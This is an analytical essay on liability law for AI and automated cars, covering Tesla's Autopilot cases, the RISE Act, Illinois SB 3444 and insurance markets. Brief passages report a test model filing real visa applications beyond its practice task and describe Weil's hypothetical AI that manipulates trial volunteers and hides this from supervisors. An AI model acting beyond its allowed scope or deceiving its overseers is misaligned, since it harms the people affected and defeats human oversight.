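The clearest evidence of excessive trust concerns Level 2 systems, whose makers don't promise to pay for crashes. In 2024 the American road safety regulator closed an investigation that had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. These drivers were legally responsible for their cars, and some of them died.

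Ordinary motor insurance protects drivers from most of the cost of injuring others, so moral hazard could still play some part. But insurance can't explain why people would watch the road less when a particular system is on, because drivers of cars without Autopilot have the same insurance.

Names explain some of people's trust in driver-assistance systems. In 2019 the IIHS asked about 2,000 people about five such systems, giving them only the names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. None of these people had a promise of compensation or experience of the system to go on.

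Design and experience matter as well. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, 53 per cent of those using General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a less misleading name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, which may encourage them to think the car needs no supervision.

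Even a driver who ignores the advertising can come to trust a system too much because it usually works. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, far more often than a human driver would. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake in the first three months, and may have stopped watching by then. The driver's trust is based on real performance, but over far too few miles to reveal a rare danger.

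A liability pledge could in principle help by making clear when drivers may stop watching the road. Mercedes' promise applied while Drive Pilot was on, and the system could be switched on only in certain conditions. Drivers might still get into the habit of looking away and do so on roads where the promise doesn't apply. Mercedes sold too few cars with Drive Pilot to show whether this happens.

According to the law firm Weightmans, Britain's 2024 Act lets the government reserve terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles. It also makes it an offence to use marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. Since names alone can change what people think is safe, these rules probably do more to prevent excessive trust than any change in who pays after a crash.

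### The Benavides verdict

An American jury also had to consider how far Tesla's marketing was to blame for a driver's inattention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

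The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers of its limits. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

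Later that month, Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025)). It argued, among other things, that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Electrek (2026), which agreed with the ruling, notes that Tesla had used those claims to sell the system for years and had turned down a $60 million settlement. It adds that dozens of similar cases are under way.

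Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) opposed the punitive damages. A trade association for property and casualty insurers supported the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

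The jury's division of blame fits the evidence on excessive trust fairly well. It held McGee, who knew he was supposed to be watching, mainly responsible, but it also held Tesla responsible for making inattention more likely. One verdict can't show how much the name or the marketing contributed to this crash, because a driver without any assistance might also have reached for a dropped phone. A large award still gives makers a reason to choose names carefully and monitor drivers, even when the contract makes the driver responsible.

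The case is less encouraging for anyone who relies on lawsuits for compensation, since Tesla's appeal was still pending more than seven years after the crash. Britain's 2018 Act should spare victims that wait by making the insurer pay first, but only when a car is legally driving itself. Autopilot does not qualify because it requires a driver's supervision. Someone in Britain hit by a car using a similar system would have an ordinary claim against the driver, whose insurer would normally pay. They would still have to prove a defect to get anything from the carmaker.

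## What the liability shields proposed for AI would do

American legislators are trying to settle in advance who pays for harm caused by AI in general, as Britain did for automated cars. They disagree about the answer: some want to protect AI developers from lawsuits, while others want to make developers easier to sue. None of their federal bills had become law by early December 2026, so for now victims have to rely on ordinary liability law, which is mostly state law.

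Lawyers are unsure how much that law offers people harmed by AI. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, but "no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful, telling a Senate hearing that judges could adapt old liability principles to AI. Ohm still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. The uncertainty matters because a liability shield takes nothing from people whose claims would have failed anyway.

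### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

Suppose a radiologist uses AI software that overlooks a tumour, and sends the patient home. Today the patient can try to sue both the radiologist and the software's developer. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would usually end the claim against the developer. Its full text, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), gives developers immunity for errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses an AI product to serve a client. In return the developer must:

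- publish a model card before release, describing the training data, test results, limitations and safeguards at least as rigorously as its competitors do
- publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those hidden from users, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety and justifying each omission
- give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and suitable uses.

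The immunity does not cover "recklessness or willful misconduct", and claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation survive.

The patient could still sue the radiologist, but would normally have to prove carelessness. Suppose the same fault harms 100 patients, who each lose $200,000, and a careful radiologist would have caught the mistake in 30 of the cases. Those 30 patients could recover a total of $6 million. The other 70 could not recover their $14 million in losses from anyone, even if the developer was careless.

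The bill's definition of an error widens this gap. An error includes a false or incomplete output "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, so the immunity covers the kind of mistake for which a careless developer would otherwise be liable. But an output whose harm nobody could have foreseen might fall outside the immunity, unless it also counts as a failure to do something the product claims to do.

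The immunity also extends beyond claims by clients. If a footbridge collapses because an engineer relied on faulty AI calculations, an injured pedestrian would have no claim against the developer either.

Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If a developer learned on 1 March that its software sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, and a patient got the wrong dose on 20 March, the developer would keep its immunity unless the delay was reckless. If it had not updated the documents by April, it would lose immunity only for harm that the missing update caused.

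In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Doctors who may have to pay for a program's mistakes have a reason to read its documentation and choose a better program, and the bill would force developers to publish instructions that many of them keep private. But doctors would pay only for mistakes they should have caught, so they have less reason to care about the rest. Developers also wouldn't have to make their programs accurate to qualify for immunity, as long as their model cards were honest.

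The bill is still in committee, according to the legislative tracker PolicySoup (*RISE Act of 2025*), and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors. Its proposed start date of 1 December 2025 passed without a vote, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Illinois SB 3444: a shield for the largest disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would protect AI developers from liability for "critical harms". It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing or took more than 10^26 operations to train. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion of damage to property. It must also result either from somebody making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the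 model doing something "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. A weapon that injures 20 people and does little property damage wouldn't count, although some news reports list weapons as a separate kind of critical harm.

The developer qualifies for the bill's protection if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a report on its safety tests when it released the model. Recklessness roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A developer might therefore still have to pay if its tests showed that its model could help people make nerve gas and it released the model anyway, but the bill would protect a developer that was merely careless and ran tests too poor to reveal the danger.

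These conditions are fairly easy to meet:

1. The protocol has to describe how the developer tests for dangers and what it does about them, but nobody has to approve it.
2. The developer only has to follow the protocol "prior to the release". The protocol must include a plan to monitor a model that the developer runs itself, but a developer that later abandoned the plan could keep its protection.
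3. A developer can skip both publications for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.
4. A developer with a similar protocol also qualifies if it agrees to follow the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or lets a federal agency test its models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

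Victims could still sue whoever used the model, but someone who releases nerve gas in a train station probably couldn't pay for the injuries. Victims would have a better chance of being compensated if a company had deployed the AI agent that harmed them. Victims could also bring any claim they have under federal law, since a state can't take that away.

The bill also has a perverse threshold. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an agent that disrupts hospital equipment, each serious injury costs $1 million, and victims would win their cases under ordinary law. For comparison, the last column shows what reactor owners and their insurers would pay after a nuclear accident of the same size.

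| People seriously injured | Total harm | Developer pays under SB 3444 | Nuclear industry would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 99 | $99 million | $99 million | $99 million |
| 100 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| 20,000 | $20 billion | $0 | About $16.3 billion |

Under SB 3444, a developer's liability disappears at the hundredth injury. If damages were $1 million per injury, the developer would owe $99 million for 99 injuries and nothing for 100. A nuclear operator's liability, by contrast, only stops growing once the damage reaches the cap. In court, an AI developer might therefore gain by arguing that its model had injured more people than the victims claimed.

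An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supports approaches like Illinois's SB 3444 because they focus on reducing "the risk of serious harm" (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). In its testimony, OpenAI also argued for a federal framework in place of inconsistent state rules, and SB 3444 would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. OpenAI had previously focused mostly on opposing restrictive bills, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

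SB 3444 stalled soon afterwards. The Senate extended its committee deadline three times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill history, *SB3444* (2026). That month legislators passed a different safety bill, SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports. The law requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk and to pay for yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only public authorities can enforce it, so victims can't sue a developer for breaking it. But it has no liability shield, and people keep any claims they already had.

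### The White House task force: relief from agencies, not from victims

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration presented lawsuits as an alternative to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to ensure safety was "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump formed after a series of break-ins by AI models, told developers to report incidents and repair any harm.

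Its advice a month later was gentler. At a meeting on 12 November, the task force's officials urged federal agencies to limit "regulatory liability" after cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer, because they thought the threat of regulatory action was discouraging companies from sharing information. This account, in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), comes from an unnamed official because the meeting was private.

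**This advice concerns penalties from agencies, not victims' claims.** If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the hospital has to cancel operations, a regulator that followed the advice might not fine the developer, but the hospital and its patients could still sue. The task force cannot remove their claims, because that would take a law.

For the same reason, the advice may increase reporting less than the officials hope. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into a supplier's network. If the incident becomes known, the developer faces a $10 million fine and $20 million in damages. If the developer stays silent, the incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered anyway.

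| | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | $30 million | $6 million |
| No fine for companies that report | $20 million | $6 million |

Staying silent still costs the developer less, because most of the cost of reporting comes from the supplier's lawsuit. Concern for its reputation, a legal duty to report or a larger penalty for concealment could still lead the developer to report. The advice would work better for incidents that broke a rule but did little damage, and reports of these are useful because they can reveal a fault before it injures anyone.

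### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Other American proposals go in the opposite direction.

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, broken promises, defective products | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Much the same, with a separate duty of care | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
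| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by AI agents | Introduced in the Senate, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm to others, even after reasonable care | House draft, October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would treat an AI system as a product. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who introduced it with the Democrat Dick Durbin, compared it to the law that lets parents sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, September 2025). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would let individuals, groups of victims and public prosecutors sue in federal court. It would make developers liable for defective products even if they "exercised all possible care".

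That is less strict than it sounds. A victim who claims a design was defective must usually prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to proving that the developer should have done better. The victim can skip this step if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill does not define that phrase, as the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out.

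A rule on evidence may help victims more. If a pharmacy's chatbot told a customer to take ten times the correct dose, the AI LEAD Act would let a jury infer that the product was defective, because properly working chatbots don't normally do this. The customer would not need an expert to identify the fault in the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks the main obstacle for victims is that they "can't prove what they can't see" inside a developer's laboratory. The institute's own model bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, while SB 3444 would impose the least liability for roughly the same disasters.

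The AI LEAD Act also covers developers that cannot pay damages. If a start-up's diagnostic software injured a patient and the start-up had gone bankrupt, the patient could recover damages from the hospital that deployed the software, as if the hospital were the developer. Hospitals would then have a reason to check whether a supplier could pay damages. Smaller suppliers would find it harder to sell to them, even if their products were safe.

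Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of nearly 300 pages contains similar rules. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft would also repeal Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, two years after the bill became law. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she had been working on the draft with the White House.

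Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy wrote a narrower bill about AI agents that hack into computers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would impose both civil and criminal liability. Accounts of the standard differ. Before Hawley introduced the bill, Roll Call reported that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes developers as liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. Both the RISE Act and SB 3444 leave reckless developers liable, so a bill limited to recklessness could be compatible with those shields, while one based on reasonable care would conflict with them.

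Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act goes furthest. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue. One such third party would be a bank that lost money because somebody else's AI agent attacked it.

### Which state laws would survive?

American injury law is mostly state law, so a federal bill can greatly change victims' rights by overriding it. The RISE Act would override state law directly. If a developer met the Act's conditions, patients could not avoid the immunity by suing under their own state's law.

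The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give people stronger protection. Blackburn's draft would override some state rules, such as those on digital copies of a person's voice or face, but it preserves "generally applicable law", including ordinary negligence law. Barnes & Thornburg therefore warns companies not to assume they can stop working to comply with state AI laws.

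In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Rozen (2026) reports that it would bar states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but let them regulate how people use AI. Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI, so victims could probably still use it. The draft might override state laws that make frontier developers strictly liable, as well as laws that shield them from liability.

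Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, and it was not clear whether victims could sue a developer that broke the new duty. If victims couldn't sue under the bill and it also overrode state injury claims, it could in effect shield developers from liability.

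### Europe's broader liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so its makers are liable for harm caused by defects. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect, or that it caused the harm, if the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove and the claim is likely to be right.

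The directive also ends countries' option to cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products. The 1985 rules allowed such caps if they were at least €70 million. Under the directive, a company can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses, so somebody who loses savings through bad AI advice cannot claim compensation under it. Makers can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product, unless a country drops this defence. This defence could matter a good deal for AI, whose faults often surprise its developers.

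Under SB 3444, a developer could gain immunity in Illinois partly by following European safety requirements, and still have to pay damages in Europe for the same disaster.

### Who would pay instead?

The vaccine and nuclear laws protected makers but also let injured people seek compensation from other sources. These were the vaccine injury fund, the reactor owners' insurance and shared payments, or, under the hurried swine flu law of 1976, the government itself.

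The RISE Act and SB 3444 would limit liability for AI without guaranteeing compensation. Neither text contains a fund, an insurance requirement or a promise of public money. That makes them closer to a Good Samaritan law for first aid than to the 1986 vaccine law, which paired a liability shield with a compensation program.

The RISE Act comes closer to providing another source of compensation, because many doctors and lawyers carry malpractice insurance. But that insurance pays only when the professional is liable, so it would do nothing for the 70 patients whose radiologists were careful. Under SB 3444, 100 families who lost someone to an AI-assisted chemical attack might have only the attacker to sue. Illinois legislators could have required each protected developer to carry, say, $500 million of insurance, as a reactor site does.

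Supporters of a shield could reply that a payment scheme is unnecessary if the shield keeps valuable products on sale. This argument was strong for vaccines, because some makers had stopped selling them and in 1976 insurers had refused to cover the others. It is weaker for AI so far. Lummis' office argues that legal uncertainty discourages investment in AI for professionals, but gives no example of a developer that withdrew or withheld a product because of it.

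### The guarantees AI companies already give

AI companies do promise to pay for one kind of harm, copyright infringement. Microsoft offered a copyright indemnity in 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises to business customers later that year. If an advertising agency uses an AI system to write a leaflet, and a newspaper sues because the leaflet copies one of its articles, the newspaper keeps its claim and the AI company pays the damages the agency owes. The indemnity therefore moves the cost towards the developer, which is the opposite of what the RISE Act would do.

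The promises have conditions. Microsoft, for instance, requires customers to leave its content filters on, which limits moral hazard. The promises cover copyright and similar claims against the customer, so a member of the public who is poisoned by following an AI system's advice gets nothing from them.

Developers probably find copyright claims easier to cover because filters can reduce the risk, and because American law caps the damages a court can award in place of proven losses at $150,000 per work. An AI agent that shuts down a hospital could do far more damage. Business customers can also demand an indemnity before they sign a contract, which a stranger injured by an AI system has no chance to do.

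Individual users can recover much less. OpenAI's terms for them have limited its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, though some courts refuse to enforce such limits after a physical injury.

The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. If a two-person firm builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model, its contract may make it liable for the model's mistakes, and it may not have enough money to compensate injured patients. The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited the developer's liability.

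## Whether the proposed AI shields would earn trust

Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 would promise to pay anyone, so neither could earn trust the way a sound compensation guarantee can. They might earn some in another way, because both require developers to publish information about safety. Five questions help to compare them with the vaccine and nuclear schemes:

1. Who funds the payments? A promise restrains a developer only if the developer bears the cost.
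2. Is the amount large enough to deter an unsafe developer, and to show buyers which developers are safe?
3. Are the victims users, who can refuse a product, or bystanders, who can't?
4. Could money make up for the worst harm?
5. Does anyone independent measure safety? If nobody does, the public can't tell when its trust should fall.

The last two columns of the table imagine versions of the American vaccine fund and nuclear scheme for AI.

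| | RISE Act | SB 3444 | Vaccine-style fund | Nuclear-style scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who funds the payments?** | Only careless professionals and their insurers | Only whoever used or deployed the model | Users, through a flat charge | Developers, through insurance and pooled payments |
| **Is the amount large enough?** | No | Not for the largest disasters | No, since safe and unsafe developers pay the same | It deters up to the cap, but a compulsory payment is no signal |
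| **Who are the victims?** | Mostly professionals' clients | Mostly bystanders | Mostly users | Mostly bystanders |
| **Could money repair the worst harm?** | Often, but not a death | No | For single injuries, not mass deaths | Only up to the cap, and not deaths |
| **Does anyone independent measure safety?** | No | Not necessarily | A regulator would have to | Insurers and a regulator would have to |

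The RISE Act does better than the table suggests if the people choosing the software read the developer's documentation. A hospital that sees a program's published error rate double can switch to another, so its trust would depend on how safe the program is. The developer has a reason to be honest because it could still be sued for fraud. But the developer tests its own product, and the patient probably never sees the results.

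SB 3444 does worse, since the harms it covers would mostly fall on people who never chose to use the model. Passengers gassed on a train, for example, would have had no chance to read a safety report and decline the risk.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the objection that if taxpayers paid for a vaccine-style fund, the public would bear the losses while developers kept the profits. It finds more support for state-funded schemes where the government takes part in the risky activity, for example by running a regulatory sandbox.

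### Have insurers refused to cover AI?

Supporters of a shield argue that developers can't insure against the largest disasters, just as vaccine makers couldn't in 1976. Insurers' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 partly supports this argument.

Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures a customer. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such forms. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in the market's growth.

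Other insurers have begun to sell cover. Armilla launched AI liability insurance through the Lloyd's market in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, followed in July. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, checked 55 threats against 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. They found policies that cover answers invented by AI, copyright claims and deepfake fraud. They relied on what insurers say in public, and the actual contracts may be less generous.

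The new policies pay at most $50 million. If each serious injury cost $1 million, the largest policy would run out after 50 injuries, while SB 3444's shield begins at 100.

Most existing insurance cover for AI is accidental. In March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that hasn't priced the risk has no reason to inspect it, so the public can currently learn almost nothing about the safety of a company's AI from its premium. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

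Insurers worry most about a fault in a model that thousands of their customers share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 per cent of the models that businesses build on. An insurer could absorb a very large loss at one customer, but a mistake by one of these suppliers could cause losses at many customers at once. Leung and colleagues report that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described such a mistake as "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

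The insurance problem is real, but it justifies a high cap or a public backstop better than it justifies SB 3444. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though it would strain them, and that larger ones would be almost impossible to insure privately. SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for far smaller disasters.

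A shield would also hold back the liability insurance market, and supporters cite the lack of that market as a reason for a shield. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so a developer that nobody can sue has little to insure. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California working group that insurance probably won't work without liability.

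### Other arguments for a shield

Uncertain law makes it hard for developers to plan. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland (2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) that "it remains unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible" for securing their models against misuse. A shield would settle the question, but so would strict liability, because a developer that knew it would always have to pay could estimate the cost and add it to its prices. The uncertainty is a good reason for a clear rule, whichever side it favours.

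Supporters of the shields can reply that nobody holds a telephone company responsible for frauds committed by phone, and that people can misuse AI in even more ways. This is a fair argument for limiting liability when a criminal uses a model, but it hardly applies to a medical program that misses a tumour. It is also weaker for AI than for telephones, because developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, which can't be done with a telephone.

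Another argument for a shield is that AI developers, like vaccine makers, capture only part of the value they create. This is a weak reason when the benefit goes to customers, who can pay a higher price. It is a better reason when the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, as when an AI system helps to discover a drug that other firms can copy. Even then, a subsidy would do less damage to developers' incentive to be careful.

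The argument from incident reporting has become more important since October 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and none of the applications went through. Federal guidance published that month asks developers to share near misses as well as incidents.

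But Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report shows what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff needs. A shield would therefore remove one reason for developers to stay silent. However, SB 3444 would protect developers only after a disaster, and the RISE Act would protect them only when professionals use their products, so neither would do much to encourage reporting of events like the visa applications.

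Congress could instead stop plaintiffs from using incident reports as evidence, while leaving their claims intact. Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Victims would lose some evidence under either measure, but they would lose much more under a shield.

### What a shield would take away

The critics' main complaint is that a shield weakens deterrence. The size of this effect depends on how much the developer could have paid. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so if its model did $1 trillion of damage, it would bear 5 per cent of the loss. If the developer had been careless but not reckless, SB 3444 would remove that liability. It would also remove all of the developer's liability for a $5 billion disaster, which the developer could have paid for in full. The bill therefore weakens deterrence most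 for disasters that are big enough to qualify for the shield but small enough for the developer to afford.

Current law may not deter developers much either. In his Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil argues that a victim has to show that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a developer did all the standard tests and someone still tricked its model into running a huge internet scam, the victims would probably lose in court. A shield would therefore take little away from these victims, but it would stop courts and legislators from developing a stricter rule.

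Lawsuits can uncover dangers, a benefit that Goldberg and Zipursky emphasise, and a shield would also prevent some of these discoveries. However, the threat of a lawsuit can lead companies to hide what they know. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, companies sometimes suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It is unclear which effect would be larger for AI. Published audits could reveal some of the facts that lawsuits would, but auditors rarely investigate how a particular person was injured.

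Finally, a shield would shift losses from developers to others. If 1,000 people were injured, their families, employers and health insurers would bear the cost, and the government would probably help. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments can't credibly promise not to help victims after a major disaster. If so, SB 3444 would create an unwritten, taxpayer-funded guarantee. Developers would pay nothing for it, however dangerous their systems, and injured people would have no firm promise of payment.

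### Why the comparisons may fail

A vaccine injury table works because doctors know roughly how soon a reaction should follow a shot. Nobody has agreed on a similar table for AI. Such a table might include a presumption that a chatbot caused an overdose if the patient took the dose it recommended within a day of the advice. But no time limit could separate a chatbot's part in someone's depression from the effects of a divorce, and a fund that paid every such claim would have the same problem as a vaccine fund that paid for coincidental deaths.

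AI also changes much faster than vaccines. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, a rate that would increase it eightfold during a one-year insurance policy. A model that caused injuries might be out of use by the time a committee agreed on a table entry.

Vaccine funds are also meant to counter underuse, which doesn't seem to be a problem for AI. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025. More Americans are using AI though trust in it remains low, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A guarantee might still help people who overestimate the risk, but compared with a vaccine fund, it would have less underuse to correct and more potential to encourage use that isn't worth the risk.

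The nuclear comparison fails in other ways. Weil thinks a liability cap makes little sense for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would do the same for a very powerful AI system. A reactor accident also happens in one place, at a plant with an obvious owner, while an AI disaster might involve a developer, a company that adapted the model and a criminal who misused it.

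There are also far fewer AI developers to share the cost. The owners of 95 reactors can raise about $15 billion by paying $158 million for each reactor. Three AI developers paying $158 million each would raise $474 million, so they would have to pay about $5 billion each to match the reactor owners.

Automated cars are a better comparison in one respect, because software makes the decisions and can change overnight. But insurers can count a car's injuries per million miles and compare them with a human driver's. Trout and colleagues suggest measuring AI use by the number of requests or the amount of text processed. That would help, but requests for drug doses are much more dangerous than the same number of requests for recipes.

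### Other ways to make developers pay

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. A court can't punish a developer after a catastrophe that has bankrupted the developer or destroyed the court. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable for ordinary harm and add punitive damages when that harm was a near miss for something much worse.

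Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. It struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining and hides the problem from its supervisors. Some volunteers suffer serious side effects and sue. Compensating them might cost a few million dollars, but the system has also shown that it will deceive people, and a more capable system might do so on a far larger scale.

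The extra damages should equal the harm of the catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected for each one. For a $1 trillion catastrophe:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages for each near miss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 100 | $10 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion |

A large developer could pay $1 billion, but few developers could pay $100 billion. Weil accepts that the method fails if warning shots are rare, and suggests that governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do drugs.

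Trout makes four objections. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. It may be hard to identify which harms are warning signs of a catastrophe. Courts would estimate the odds of a catastrophe inconsistently. A developer facing such a vague threat might spend its money on lawyers instead of safety.

The third objection seems the most serious. A jury that thought there were 100 near misses per catastrophe would award ten times as much as one that thought there were 1,000, and neither would have much evidence for its estimate. The proposal would also give developers another reason to keep quiet about near misses that hurt someone.

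#### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout would instead charge developers before anything goes wrong. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the losses from a disaster that private insurers couldn't. If experts thought a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the fee would be $10 million. A safeguard that halved the estimated risk would save the developer $5 million.

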